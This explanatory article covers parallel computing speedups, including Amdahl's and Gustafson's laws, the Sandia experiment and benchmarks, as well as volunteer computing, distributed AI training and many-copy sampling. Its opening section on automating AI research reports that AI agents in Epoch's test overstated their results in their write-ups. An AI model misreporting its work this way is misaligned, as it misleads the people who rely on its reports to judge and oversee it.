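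Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes its finding a little more credible. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold for accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible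 that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by July.

### Can AI invent a training method?

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent better training methods by themselves. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to find a new technique that improved a model as much as one from a recent paper by human researchers. The paper's technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models had never seen it.

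OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best attempt, achieving 15% of the human technique's gain despite spending thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the technique, so their results don't show that they could have invented it.

One technique is a small sample, and the researchers who invented it may have had many failed ideas that never became papers. The result also doesn't conflict with METR's assessment, because AI can speed up research without having the central ideas. It can write code, run experiments and tune settings for human researchers. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, for instance by filtering the same text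 in different ways and training a small model on each version. Better data produced most of the efficiency gain in Patel and Han's experiments, so AI could speed up algorithmic progress considerably before it can invent a technique as good as the one in Epoch's test.

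## How much faster many processors can be

A job can also finish sooner if many processors share the work. In the laboratory example, eight processors made the analysis only six times as fast, because on average they spent 75% of their time advancing the job. In some programs, a thousand processors spend more than 98% of their time on useful work, while other programs run slower with every processor added beyond a certain point. The difference depends mainly on how much of the work must happen in sequence and how much the processors must communicate.

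### Adding up a million numbers

One processor needs 999,999 additions to add up a million numbers. A program can instead give 1,000 numbers to each of 1,000 processors, which all add at the same time and finish in 999 steps. They then combine the 1,000 partial sums in pairs. Each round of pairing halves the number of sums, so ten rounds leave a single total. The job takes 1,009 steps instead of 999,999, a speedup of 991. In general, n numbers on N processors take about n/N + log₂ N steps, as Utrecht University's *Work & Span* explains.

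Computer scientists call the total number of steps the work. The span is the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before it. If the processors pair up numbers from the start, the work is still 999,999 additions but the span is only 20, since 20 halvings reduce a million numbers to one. For n numbers, more than n/2 processors bring no further gain, because each addition uses two numbers (University of Washington lecture slides, 2012). With 500,000 processors, 500 times as many as before, the sum takes 20 steps and the speedup is 50,000, about 50 times the earlier speedup.

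On N processors, the running time can't be less than either the work divided by N or the span. A program that never leaves a processor idle while a step is ready to run takes at most the sum of the two. The ratio of work to span is therefore a good guide to how many processors a job can use.

The span depends on the algorithm. A program that keeps a running total does the same 999,999 additions, but each one needs the previous total, so the span is 999,999 and extra processors don't help. Programmers often have to replace an algorithm before they can divide a job among processors. The new algorithm may give a slightly different answer, because computers round each intermediate sum and the order of the additions has changed.

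### Amdahl's law

Most programs contain some steps that processors can share and some that they can't. The serial fraction, s, is the share of the running time on one processor that cannot be divided among processors. If the job takes one processor 1 unit of time, N processors need s for the serial part and, at best, (1 − s)/N for the rest. This gives Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

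If 5% of a program must run serially, then on 1,024 processors that part still takes 5% of the original running time and the rest takes less than 0.1%, so the program runs about 20 times faster. More processors would hardly help, because they can't shorten the serial part.

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although the paper that made the argument (Amdahl, 1967) contains no equations. Amdahl had found that about 40% of the instructions programs executed were "housekeeping", or managing data, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. Designers might halve housekeeping on a specialised machine but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Since it seemed to be sequential, it alone would limit the speedup to five to seven times. Irregular shapes and materials in real physical problems would reduce the speedup further.

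The economics of the time also favoured single processors. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times as much hardware as one and would run 1.8 times as fast. According to Grosch's law, a rule of thumb that performance rises with the square of cost, a single machine with twice the hardware would run four times as fast.

### Gustafson's law

Two decades later, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) argued that almost no one outside academic research runs the same problem on more and more processors. Engineers who get a larger machine use a finer grid or simulate more time steps, while the time they are willing to wait stays roughly constant. Gustafson, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, also found that the serial part, such as loading the program, hardly grew with the problem.

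This leads to a different formula. Let the run on N processors take 1 unit of time, and let s now be the serial share of that run. All N processors are busy for the remaining 1 − s, so a single processor would need N(1 − s) for that part, plus s for the serial part:

speedup = s + N(1 − s) = N − s(N − 1)

With 1,024 processors and s at 5%, the speedup is about 973.

| Processors | Amdahl's law, with 5% of the one-processor run serial | Gustafson's law, with 5% of the parallel run serial |
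|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 15.3 |
| 128 | 17.4 | 122 |
| 1,024 | 19.6 | 973 |
| 1 million | 20.0 | 950,000 |

The two laws don't conflict, because the 5% refers to a different running time in each. Gustafson's enlarged job would take one processor 973 units of time, of which the serial part is 0.05 units, or about 0.005%. Putting 0.005% into Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 973. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* stresses that Amdahl's fraction refers to a run on a single processor and so doesn't depend on how many processors the parallel machine has.

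Which law is more useful depends on what the user wants. A weather service that wants a more detailed forecast by the same deadline can enlarge the problem and benefit from far more processors. Someone waiting for a web page to open wants the same page sooner, so Amdahl's limit applies.

### The Sandia experiment

After a conference in November 1985, the computer scientist Alan Karp offered $100 to anyone who could show a speedup of at least 200 on a real scientific program, using a general-purpose parallel machine. Gustafson, Montry and Benner won this prize and the $1,000 Gordon Bell Award for the work they describe in *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (1988). Their machine, an NCUBE/ten, had 1,024 processors, each with half a megabyte of its own memory. They ran three programs, first on a problem small enough for a single processor and then on problems that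 grew with the number of processors.

| Program | Speedup, same problem | Speedup, problem enlarged 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Waves striking a barrier | 637 | 1,020 |
| Unstable fluid flow | 519 | 1,009 |
| Bending of a loaded beam | 502 | 1,019 |

On the fixed problem, the wave program's running time fell from three and a half hours to 20 seconds. A perfect speedup would have cut it to 12.5 seconds. Of the 7.5 seconds' difference, 4.2 were lost because each processor had only a 6 by 6 patch of grid points, which made its loops too short to run efficiently. Communication took another 2.6 seconds, and loading the program and handling input and output took 0.7.

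These fixed-size results are the stronger evidence against Amdahl's pessimism, because they keep the problem constant, as Amdahl's law assumes. They imply that only 0.06% to 0.1% of the work was serial, and that speedups were roughly a hundred times the limit Amdahl expected housekeeping to impose. Much of what looked inherently serial in 1967 turned out to depend on how people wrote their programs. For example, sending a program to 512 processors took 61 seconds when it was sent to them one at a time, but 1.3 seconds when each processor that had received it passed it on to others.

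The speedups on the enlarged problems are estimates. The largest wave problem took up 340 megabytes, too much for any single processor to hold, so nobody timed it on one. Gustafson and colleagues instead measured the share of each processor's time spent on work that a single processor would also have had to do, and added up these shares. They estimated that one processor with enough memory would have needed five months.

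The enlarged wave problem also covered only 1/32 of the simulated time that the small problem did. Its grid was 32 times finer in each direction, which required time steps 32 times shorter, but the benchmark kept the number of steps the same. Simulating the whole event would have taken almost five days instead of three and a half hours. With 1,024 processors, the engineers could have simulated the whole event in three and a half hours on a grid about ten times finer, since the work grows with the cube of the resolution. The figure of 1,020 therefore measures how much more arithmetic the machine did per second, and a user might value the resulting improvement rather less.

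The experiment did not disprove Amdahl's law. Gustafson and colleagues calculated that the serial part of the enlarged wave problem would have taken about three millionths of the running time on a single processor, and for that fraction Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1,021. Major newspapers had reported a breakthrough within days of the award, and according to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a technical report from that May, the coverage suggested that the experiment had disproved the law.

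Gustafson's short article probably added to the confusion. It gives the programs' serial fractions as 0.4% to 0.8%, but these appear to be shares of the parallel run, which don't belong in Amdahl's formula. For those fractions the formula predicts speedups of only about 110 to 200, and Gustafson asks how the much larger speedups are possible. But his complaint was about a "misuse" of the formula to argue that large parallel machines weren't worth building, and the experiment was persuasive on that point.

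### When extra processors slow a job down

Real processors have to exchange data, which can take longer than the arithmetic it supports. Amdahl's formula leaves out this time, so in the formula adding a processor never slows the work. On Sandia's machine, an arithmetic operation took 7 to 15 microseconds, but starting a message took about 350. Combining one number from each of the 1,024 processors took ten rounds of exchanges and 7.7 milliseconds, enough time for a single processor to do at least 500 operations. If each of the ten rounds in the million-number sum took as long as 70 additions, about the same ratio as on Sandia's machine, the speedup would fall from 991 to 589. Delays are much longer still between computers in different cities, such as those in volunteer networks.

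Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, describes such costs with a formula called the universal scalability law:

speedup = N ÷ (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

The coefficient σ (sigma) measures contention, which is time spent queuing for something that only one processor can use at a time. κ (kappa) measures the time spent keeping different processors' copies of the same data consistent. If κ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, with σ as the serial fraction.

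If κ is above zero, the speedup reaches a peak and then falls. Each processor's share of the work shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the time it spends coordinating with all the others grows roughly in proportion to N. Beyond some number of processors, another one adds more coordination than it saves in work. The peak comes at

N = √((1 − σ)/κ)

For example, if σ is 5% and κ is 0.0001, the speedup peaks at 14.4 with about 97 processors. With 1,024 processors it is only 6.5, less than the 6.9 with ten.

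Gunther's examples of programs that behave this way include online reservation systems and databases, where many processors change the same records. Searching a text in parallel needs almost no coordination, so both coefficients can be close to zero. Gunther compares the effect of coordination to Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores* (2011) applies the same formula to software on multicore chips. Engineers measure throughput at several loads, fit the two coefficients to the results, and use them to estimate where throughput will start to fall.

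The law does not apply to every program. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) explains that its κ term assumes each processor interacts with all the others, or with a constant fraction of them. In Sandia's wave program, each processor exchanged the edges of its patch with only four neighbours, however many processors there were, so the enlarged problem took almost exactly as long on 1,024 processors as on four. A programmer who finds that a job runs fastest on 97 processors may therefore be able to raise that number by reorganising how the processors communicate.

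### From faster processors to more of them

Parallel machines spread slowly because single processors kept getting faster. *The Efficiency of Parallel Processing*, a Los Alamos article written when machines with two to four processors were about to appear, describes single-processor systems as already close to their maximum performance. This was premature for ordinary microprocessors. Until about 2003, anyone with a slow program could still double its speed by waiting less than two years for a new chip.

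Manufacturers mostly stopped raising clock speeds in the mid-2000s because chips were producing about as much heat as a computer could remove. Transistors were still shrinking, so more fit on each chip, and manufacturers used them to add a second core, then four cores, then dozens. Programs written for one core gained little from the additional cores until someone rewrote them.

GPUs take the idea further. An ordinary core uses many of its transistors to run a single sequence of instructions quickly, for instance by predicting which instruction will come next. A GPU uses more of its transistors for arithmetic and applies each instruction to many pieces of data at once. This principle goes back to the Illiac IV, a 1970s supercomputer. *Historical Perspective*, a textbook's history of parallel computing, sums up the machines built on it as "Attractive Idea, Many Attempts, No Lasting Successes".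 GPUs succeeded with a similar approach because graphics, and later AI, provided a huge market for chips that repeat the same arithmetic on millions of numbers.

LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, is now the world's fastest supercomputer on the standard ranking. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists it with 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 billion cycles per second, about half the clock speed of the two-chip server in the UC Riverside example. Its peak rate works out to 128 arithmetic operations per core per cycle, or nearly 1.8 billion for the whole machine. LineShine has no GPUs, although the next four machines on the list rely on them. It was still first in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

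### Peak speed and two benchmarks

The ranking uses the High Performance Linpack (HPL) benchmark, which solves a large system of equations that can each involve every unknown. A second benchmark, High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), solves equations that each involve only a few unknowns, as in many simulations of heat or structures. The table combines the June list with TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). Speeds are in petaflops (10¹⁵ FLOP per second).

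| Machine | Peak | HPL | HPL as share of peak | HPCG | HPCG as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,736 | 2,198 | 80% | 22.0 | 0.8% |
| El Capitan | 2,821 | 1,809 | 64% | 17.4 | 0.6% |
| Frontier | 2,056 | 1,353 | 66% | 14.1 | 0.7% |
| Aurora | 1,980 | 1,012 | 51% | 5.6 | 0.3% |
| Fugaku | 537 | 442 | 82% | 16.0 | 3.0% |

LineShine's 80% of peak speed on HPL is high for a machine with nearly 14 million cores. Even if serial work caused the whole shortfall, the serial fraction would be only about 18 billionths under Amdahl's law. But HPL lets operators choose the problem size, so they pick one large enough to suit the machine, much as Gustafson recommended.

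HPL also suits machines that are better at arithmetic than at moving data. HPCG Benchmark's *HPCG, HPL, STREAMS* explains that if the number of unknowns doubles, HPL's arithmetic grows eightfold while its memory traffic grows only fourfold. In a large HPL problem, the processors therefore do many calculations with each number they fetch. In HPCG, arithmetic and memory traffic both grow in proportion to the size of the problem, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. Each processor must also exchange data with about 26 neighbours on average, and the whole machine must repeatedly combine numbers into a single total, as in the million-number sum.

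Even a single chip would fall far short of its peak speed on HPCG, because its memory can't supply numbers as fast as the chip can process them. Coordination among the processors therefore doesn't account for the whole loss of more than 99%. Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020, has only a fifth of LineShine's peak speed but 73% of its HPCG score, largely because Fugaku's chips have fast memory relative to their arithmetic speed.

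HPCG Benchmark describes the two results as "bookends" for the performance of real applications, with HPL optimistic for all but a few programs and HPCG a lower bound for many. LineShine's two results differ by a factor of 100, so its top ranking is a poor guide to how fast it would run a particular program.

### Speedups greater than the number of processors

N processors should not be able to run a job more than N times as fast as one, though occasionally they seem to. One processor can imitate N processors by carrying out a step for each of them in turn. If the N processors finish in T steps, the imitation takes N × T steps. The best program for one processor therefore needs at most N × T steps, so the speedup over it can't exceed N.

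Searches can appear to break this rule. Suppose a program checks a million items in order and the answer is item 500,001. If two processors each take half the list, the one with the second half finds the answer on its first step, for an apparent speedup of 500,001. But a single processor that alternated between the two halves would have found it on its second step, so most of the speedup came from searching in a better order for that list.

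The argument assumes that a step takes the same time on either machine, but differences in memory can make this false. A job might repeatedly use 64 megabytes of data on a processor with 16 megabytes of fast memory, so the processor has to keep fetching data from slower memory. Eight such processors have 128 megabytes of fast memory between them, enough to hold all the data. They could well run the job more than eight times as fast, though part of that gain comes from the additional memory rather than the additional processors.

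The universal scalability law represents such gains with a negative σ. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* plots an example with σ at −0.1 and κ at 0.005. By the formula, 15 processors then give a speedup of 23. At 20 processors, coordination overhead cancels the gain and the speedup is 20, and 40 processors give a speedup of only about 8.

Gustafson and colleagues found a case in which four processors worked very slightly more than four times as fast as one. The four processors took 1,499.6 seconds to do 100 rounds of calculation on a beam problem, while a single processor took 1,499.8 seconds on a problem a quarter of the size. The NCUBE's processors added numbers faster when the numbers were similar in size, and dividing the beam happened to group such numbers together. The researchers inferred that arranging the equations differently would have made the single processor faster too.

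A slow single-processor program can inflate any speedup, even one well below N. Gustafson and colleagues guarded against this by comparing their results with the best serial algorithm. On the fixed-size fluid and beam problems, each processor repeated some of the other processors' calculations to reduce communication, and the researchers counted this extra 15% or so of the arithmetic as waste. They also noted that moving some calculations into the fluid program's inner loop would have raised its speedup while making the serial version slightly slower.

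Schardl's timings of matrix multiplication show that a speedup can be misleading when it is measured against a slow baseline. Dividing the Python program perfectly among the machine's 18 cores would have made it 18 times faster, but it would still have taken slightly longer than the plain C program took on one core, and about 21 times as long as the optimised C program.

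## Pooling distant computers and many copies of an AI

Messages between distant computers are slow, but some jobs split into pieces that rarely need to exchange them. On these jobs, a crowd of home computers can match the largest machines. One example is the factoring of RSA-129 in 1994, which volunteers helped with. Training an AI model is much harder to spread out, because the machines have to keep their copies of the model in agreement. A company can also run many copies of a finished model on one problem, and how much this helps depends largely on how much each copy's work relies on results from the others.

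### Volunteer computing

From 1999 to 2020, SETI@home, a project based at the University of California, Berkeley, used volunteers' home computers to search radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, explain how the project divided the work. A program separated the recorded frequencies into 256 narrow bands and cut each band into stretches of 107 seconds. A point in the sky usually took about 13 seconds to cross the telescope's view, so neighbouring stretches overlapped by 20 seconds to ensure that at least one contained the whole of a signal of that length. Each piece, or work unit, took up about half a megabyte. A volunteer's computer downloaded a work unit, analysed it and sent back a list of possible signals.

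A connection of one megabit per second could deliver a work unit in about four seconds, and an ordinary processor typically needed more than two hours to process it. The computers never had to wait for one another, so twice as many could do twice as much work. The bottleneck was the project's own 100-megabit link, which filled up with outgoing work units, so the project had to rent one ten times as fast.

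Some of the results were wrong because chips overheated, programs had bugs, and a few volunteers faked results to get credit for work they hadn't done. SETI@home sent every work unit to two computers and accepted the results only if they agreed. If they didn't, a third computer repeated the job. Processors differ slightly in how they round numbers, so the project allowed the two results to differ by up to 0.1 hertz in frequency and 1% in signal power.

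Doing everything twice halved the project's effective computing power. SETI@home later recovered most of this loss through BOINC, a general platform for volunteer projects. The server counts each computer's consecutive confirmed results (Anderson, 2019, *BOINC*). Once the count passes a threshold, the server checks that computer only occasionally, and less often as the count grows. For SETI@home, this reduced the share of computing power used for checking from half to a few percent.

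Anderson estimates that a volunteer computing project running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second costs its organisers about $100,000 a year, while renting the same computing power from Amazon would cost $42 million. Much of the difference is shifted to the volunteers, who pay for the computers and the electricity.

The volunteers also upgrade the hardware. Between 2006 and 2020 the number of computers in SETI@home fell from 350,000 to 140,000, yet its throughput rose from about 100 trillion to 600 trillion FLOP per second. The average computer had become 15 times as fast, largely because of GPUs.

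### Folding@home's peak in 2020

Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. Each moment of a simulation depends on the one before, so a long simulation is hard to divide among many computers. Its researchers instead run many short simulations from different starting shapes and combine the results into a statistical map of the shapes a protein can take and the chances of moving from one to another. In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) studied the coronavirus this way, running some simulations in rounds and using the map from each round to choose the most promising starting shapes for the next. Their huge number of short runs, on dozens of proteins, added up to 0.1 seconds of simulated motion, while a typical study covers a few millionths of a second.

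In the first months of the pandemic, the network grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million. On 13 April 2020 the project announced a speed of about 2.4 exaFLOPS (2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second), which it said was more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined (Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020)). But part of this capacity was idle because volunteers were joining faster than the researchers could prepare work for them (Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Now More Powerful Than Top 500 Supercomputers Combined* (2020)).

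Zimmerman and colleagues later estimated the peak speed more cautiously, at 1.01 exaFLOPS. They counted the devices that took part in a three-day window, about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores, and assumed that each was slower than a card released before 2015. Their estimate was still five times the peak speed of Summit, then the fastest supercomputer.

Neither figure means that Folding@home could have replaced Summit. A volunteer's machine contacted the project's servers only at the start and end of a work unit, which could be days apart. In a weather simulation, the calculation for each region uses its neighbours' latest values at every step. Suppose the simulation has a million steps and the exchange of data at each step takes 50 milliseconds over the internet. The computers would spend about 14 hours waiting for messages, even if their arithmetic took no time. If each exchange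 took 10 microseconds inside a supercomputer, the total wait would be 10 seconds. A volunteer who switched off a computer in the middle of a step would also hold up everyone else.

### Data parallelism and the critical batch size

Training an AI model resembles the weather simulation more than it does SETI@home. The most common way to share the work is data parallelism, which repeats these steps:

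1. Every machine starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. The machines divide a batch of training examples among themselves.
3. Each machine calculates a gradient from its own examples. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly.
4. The machines send each other their gradients and average them.
5. Each machine uses the average to adjust its parameters, so all the copies stay identical.

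Each round of training has to wait for the previous one. With more machines, a developer can process a larger batch in the same time, but this speeds up training only if larger batches reduce the number of rounds.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out when they do. The gradient from a few examples is a poor estimate of the gradient for the whole data set, so the model can safely move only a short way in the direction it indicates. Averaging over more examples removes some of the noise and allows a larger adjustment. Once the estimate is nearly exact, further examples add almost nothing. For a fixed level of performance and a batch of B examples, this leads to two formulas:

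steps = minimum steps × (1 + Bc/B)

examples = minimum examples × (1 + B/Bc)

Bc is the critical batch size. Training would take the minimum number of steps with very large batches and the minimum number of examples with very small ones.

| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of Bc | 11 | 1.1 |
| Bc | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times Bc | 1.1 | 11 |
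| 100 times Bc | 1.01 | 101 |

Suppose the number of machines grows in proportion to the batch size and communication takes no time, so every step takes equally long. Raising the batch size from a tenth of Bc to Bc takes ten times as many machines and makes training 5.5 times as fast. Another tenfold increase speeds up training by only a further 1.8 times and requires 5.5 times as much total arithmetic. Once the batch size reaches Bc, adding machines can at most halve the training time. The formula for steps has the same form as Amdahl's law, with the minimum number of steps as the serial part.

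McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks and found that it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. Useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of examples for image recognition to millions for an AI learning to play the video game Dota 2. The critical size also depends on what the developer wants to improve. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), a study of models trained on records of users' actions, fitted the formula for steps and found a critical size of about 570 for the loss. The critical size was about a third of that for measures that reward ranking the best items first.

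Developers want to know the critical batch size before an expensive training run. McCandlish and colleagues proposed estimating it from the noise in the gradients, and OpenAI mentioned this measure in its report on GPT-3. But in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that this estimate was several orders of magnitude too low for two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They measured the critical size directly by taking saved copies from different points in training, training each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and finding the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, grew quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens.

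This suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them during training. When Merrill and colleagues did this with the smaller model, doubling the batch size twice, they needed 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly lower loss. This saving is valuable because the steps are the part of training that more machines can't shorten.

Larger training runs can use larger batches, but the limit, called the critical batch size, grows slowly. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that it depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly on the size of the model. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the number of steps. According to Merrill and colleagues, earlier work found that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of data. If so, a run with 100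 times as much data could use batches ten times as large but would need ten times as many steps. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) predicts even slower growth, roughly with the sixth root of training compute.

### Training over slow links

Gradients are as large as the model, so exchanging them at every step requires very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained in about 235,000 steps. Over home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

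The machines can exchange data less often. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), eight groups of machines each trained a copy of a model on their own data for many steps between exchanges. At each exchange, the groups averaged how far every parameter had moved and treated the result as a single large gradient for updating a shared model, from which they all started again. The update also carried over some momentum from previous rounds, which worked much better than just averaging the copies. The final model was as good as one from ordinary data parallelism, with 500 times less communication.

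Later results suggest that the method does waste some compute, and that the waste grows with the number of groups. Epoch AI used measurements from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to calculate that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase caused the same proportional loss, 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same performance, though this extrapolates far beyond eight groups.

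The messages can also be smaller. Machines normally send each gradient value as a 32-bit number, but 8 bits or even 4 can be enough. They can also leave out most of the values and send only the largest. Both methods are lossy compression, so each machine stores what it left out and adds it to the next message. This keeps the error from building up, because a small change that keeps pointing in the same direction is eventually sent.

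In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined these methods to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 values, a participant sent only 64, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block. This reduced the block from 131,072 bits to 896, a compression ratio of 146, and an update for the whole model from 288 gigabytes to about 2. With both the compression and the less frequent exchanges, each participant sent about 4,400 times less data than it would have by uploading full gradients at every step.

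Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs could join, so the organisers had to guard against useless or dishonest contributions, as SETI@home did. They could do this without repeating the work, using a program that applied a participant's update to the model and measured whether the loss fell on a small sample of text. If the update helped more on other text than on the participant's assigned text, the program counted the assigned work as not done. It checked only some participants in each round and kept a running ranking of them all.

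### The largest distributed runs

The table shows some of the largest training runs over the internet. The compute figures use the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved groups, with up to 112 GPUs |
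| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved groups |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | 330 computers, mostly with consumer GPUs |

Covenant-72B used nearly as much arithmetic as SETI@home did in its entire history, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. It scored 67% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 66% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. It did about four percentage points worse on some tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and training data have improved since then, so better data could be making up for a loss in quality caused by the slow links. Size alone doesn't ensure a good result in such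 runs. In the same tests, Consilience scored 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing among the four options.

Pluralis-8B gives a more direct measure of the loss. *Agora* (2026) describes how its developers split the model into stages and gave each participant one stage. Each participant passed its results to whoever held the next stage. No participant ever held the whole model, so people with small GPUs could contribute. Training took 40 days, with computers joining and leaving throughout. The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional cluster would have, and the final model was almost as good as one trained centrally.

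At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. The gap may be smaller for some companies. Most of Anthropic's recent models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Epoch AI also found that the compute used in internet training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models.

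Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that training over the internet will catch up this decade, because the organisers would have to attract far more hardware. A network as fast as Folding@home at its announced peak could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, or less than half that if Zimmerman and colleagues' estimate of the peak speed is right. Many proposals for monitoring AI depend on internet training staying well behind.

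Large companies may spread training across their own sites for other reasons, such as getting enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as a separate development from community projects. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

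Another reason is that hardware in large clusters fails often. In ordinary data parallelism, one failed chip can stop all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) avoids this by dividing the chips into groups that never wait for one another. A central program combines the updates that arrive in time.

In a simulation where each chip failed once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips had a failure every 13 seconds. When the chips formed a single group that could drop its broken parts and carry on, only 40% of the cluster's capacity did useful work, compared with 86% when they were split into sixteen groups. For 300,000 chips, the figures were 80% and 98%. That is a gain of about 1.2 times, which is small compared with the savings in traffic but would be worth a great deal on a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

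### Many tries at the same problem

Using a finished model takes much less coordination. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, the tries are independent, and a reliable checker can recognise a correct answer. If p is the chance of success on one try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1%, 100 tries have a 63% chance of success, and 300 have a 95% chance.

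Running the tries at the same time also saves time. A single copy needs 100 tries on average to succeed. A hundred copies working side by side succeed in 63% of rounds, so they need about 1.6 rounds on average, which makes them 63 times as fast. However many copies run, the speedup can't exceed 1/p, the average number of tries a single copy needs. If a model succeeds on half its tries, extra copies can at most double its average speed.

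Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tried this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with tests to show whether a repair works. An open-weight model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, repaired 15.9% of the faults with one try each and 56% with 250 tries, compared with 43% for the best system at the time with one try. Across several tasks, the share of problems solved often rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tries, so each tenfold increase in tries added about the same number of solutions.

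The simple formula does not fit this result. If the model had a 15.9% chance of repairing each fault, 250 independent tries would have repaired virtually all of them. It still failed on 44%, so its chances must have varied enormously from one fault to another. Copies of a model have the same training and gaps in knowledge, so if one misunderstands a problem, the others are likely to as well, and the hundredth try is little more likely to succeed than the first. Using several different models should help if they make different mistakes.

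A checker that makes mistakes also limits the gain. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. If 1% of tries are correct, then out of 10,000 tries it accepts 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones. An accepted answer has only about an even chance of being right, and more tries don't improve the odds. Multiplying the factors together checks a factorization perfectly, and a computer can check a formal proof, but there is no comparable check for a business plan or a research proposal.

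Without a checker, the copies can vote. This works well if the correct answer is the most common one. But if 20% of the copies find the correct answer and 30% make the same mistake, adding more copies makes the mistake more likely to win the vote.

### Teams of agents

Copies of a model can also work as a team of agents that divide a task, use tools such as web browsers, and exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 configurations, all with matched amounts of computing, and found that the results depended heavily on the task.

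| Task | Change in performance compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial reasoning, with a central coordinator | +81% |
| Web navigation, without a central coordinator | +9% |
| Planning, where each step limits the next | −39% to −70% |

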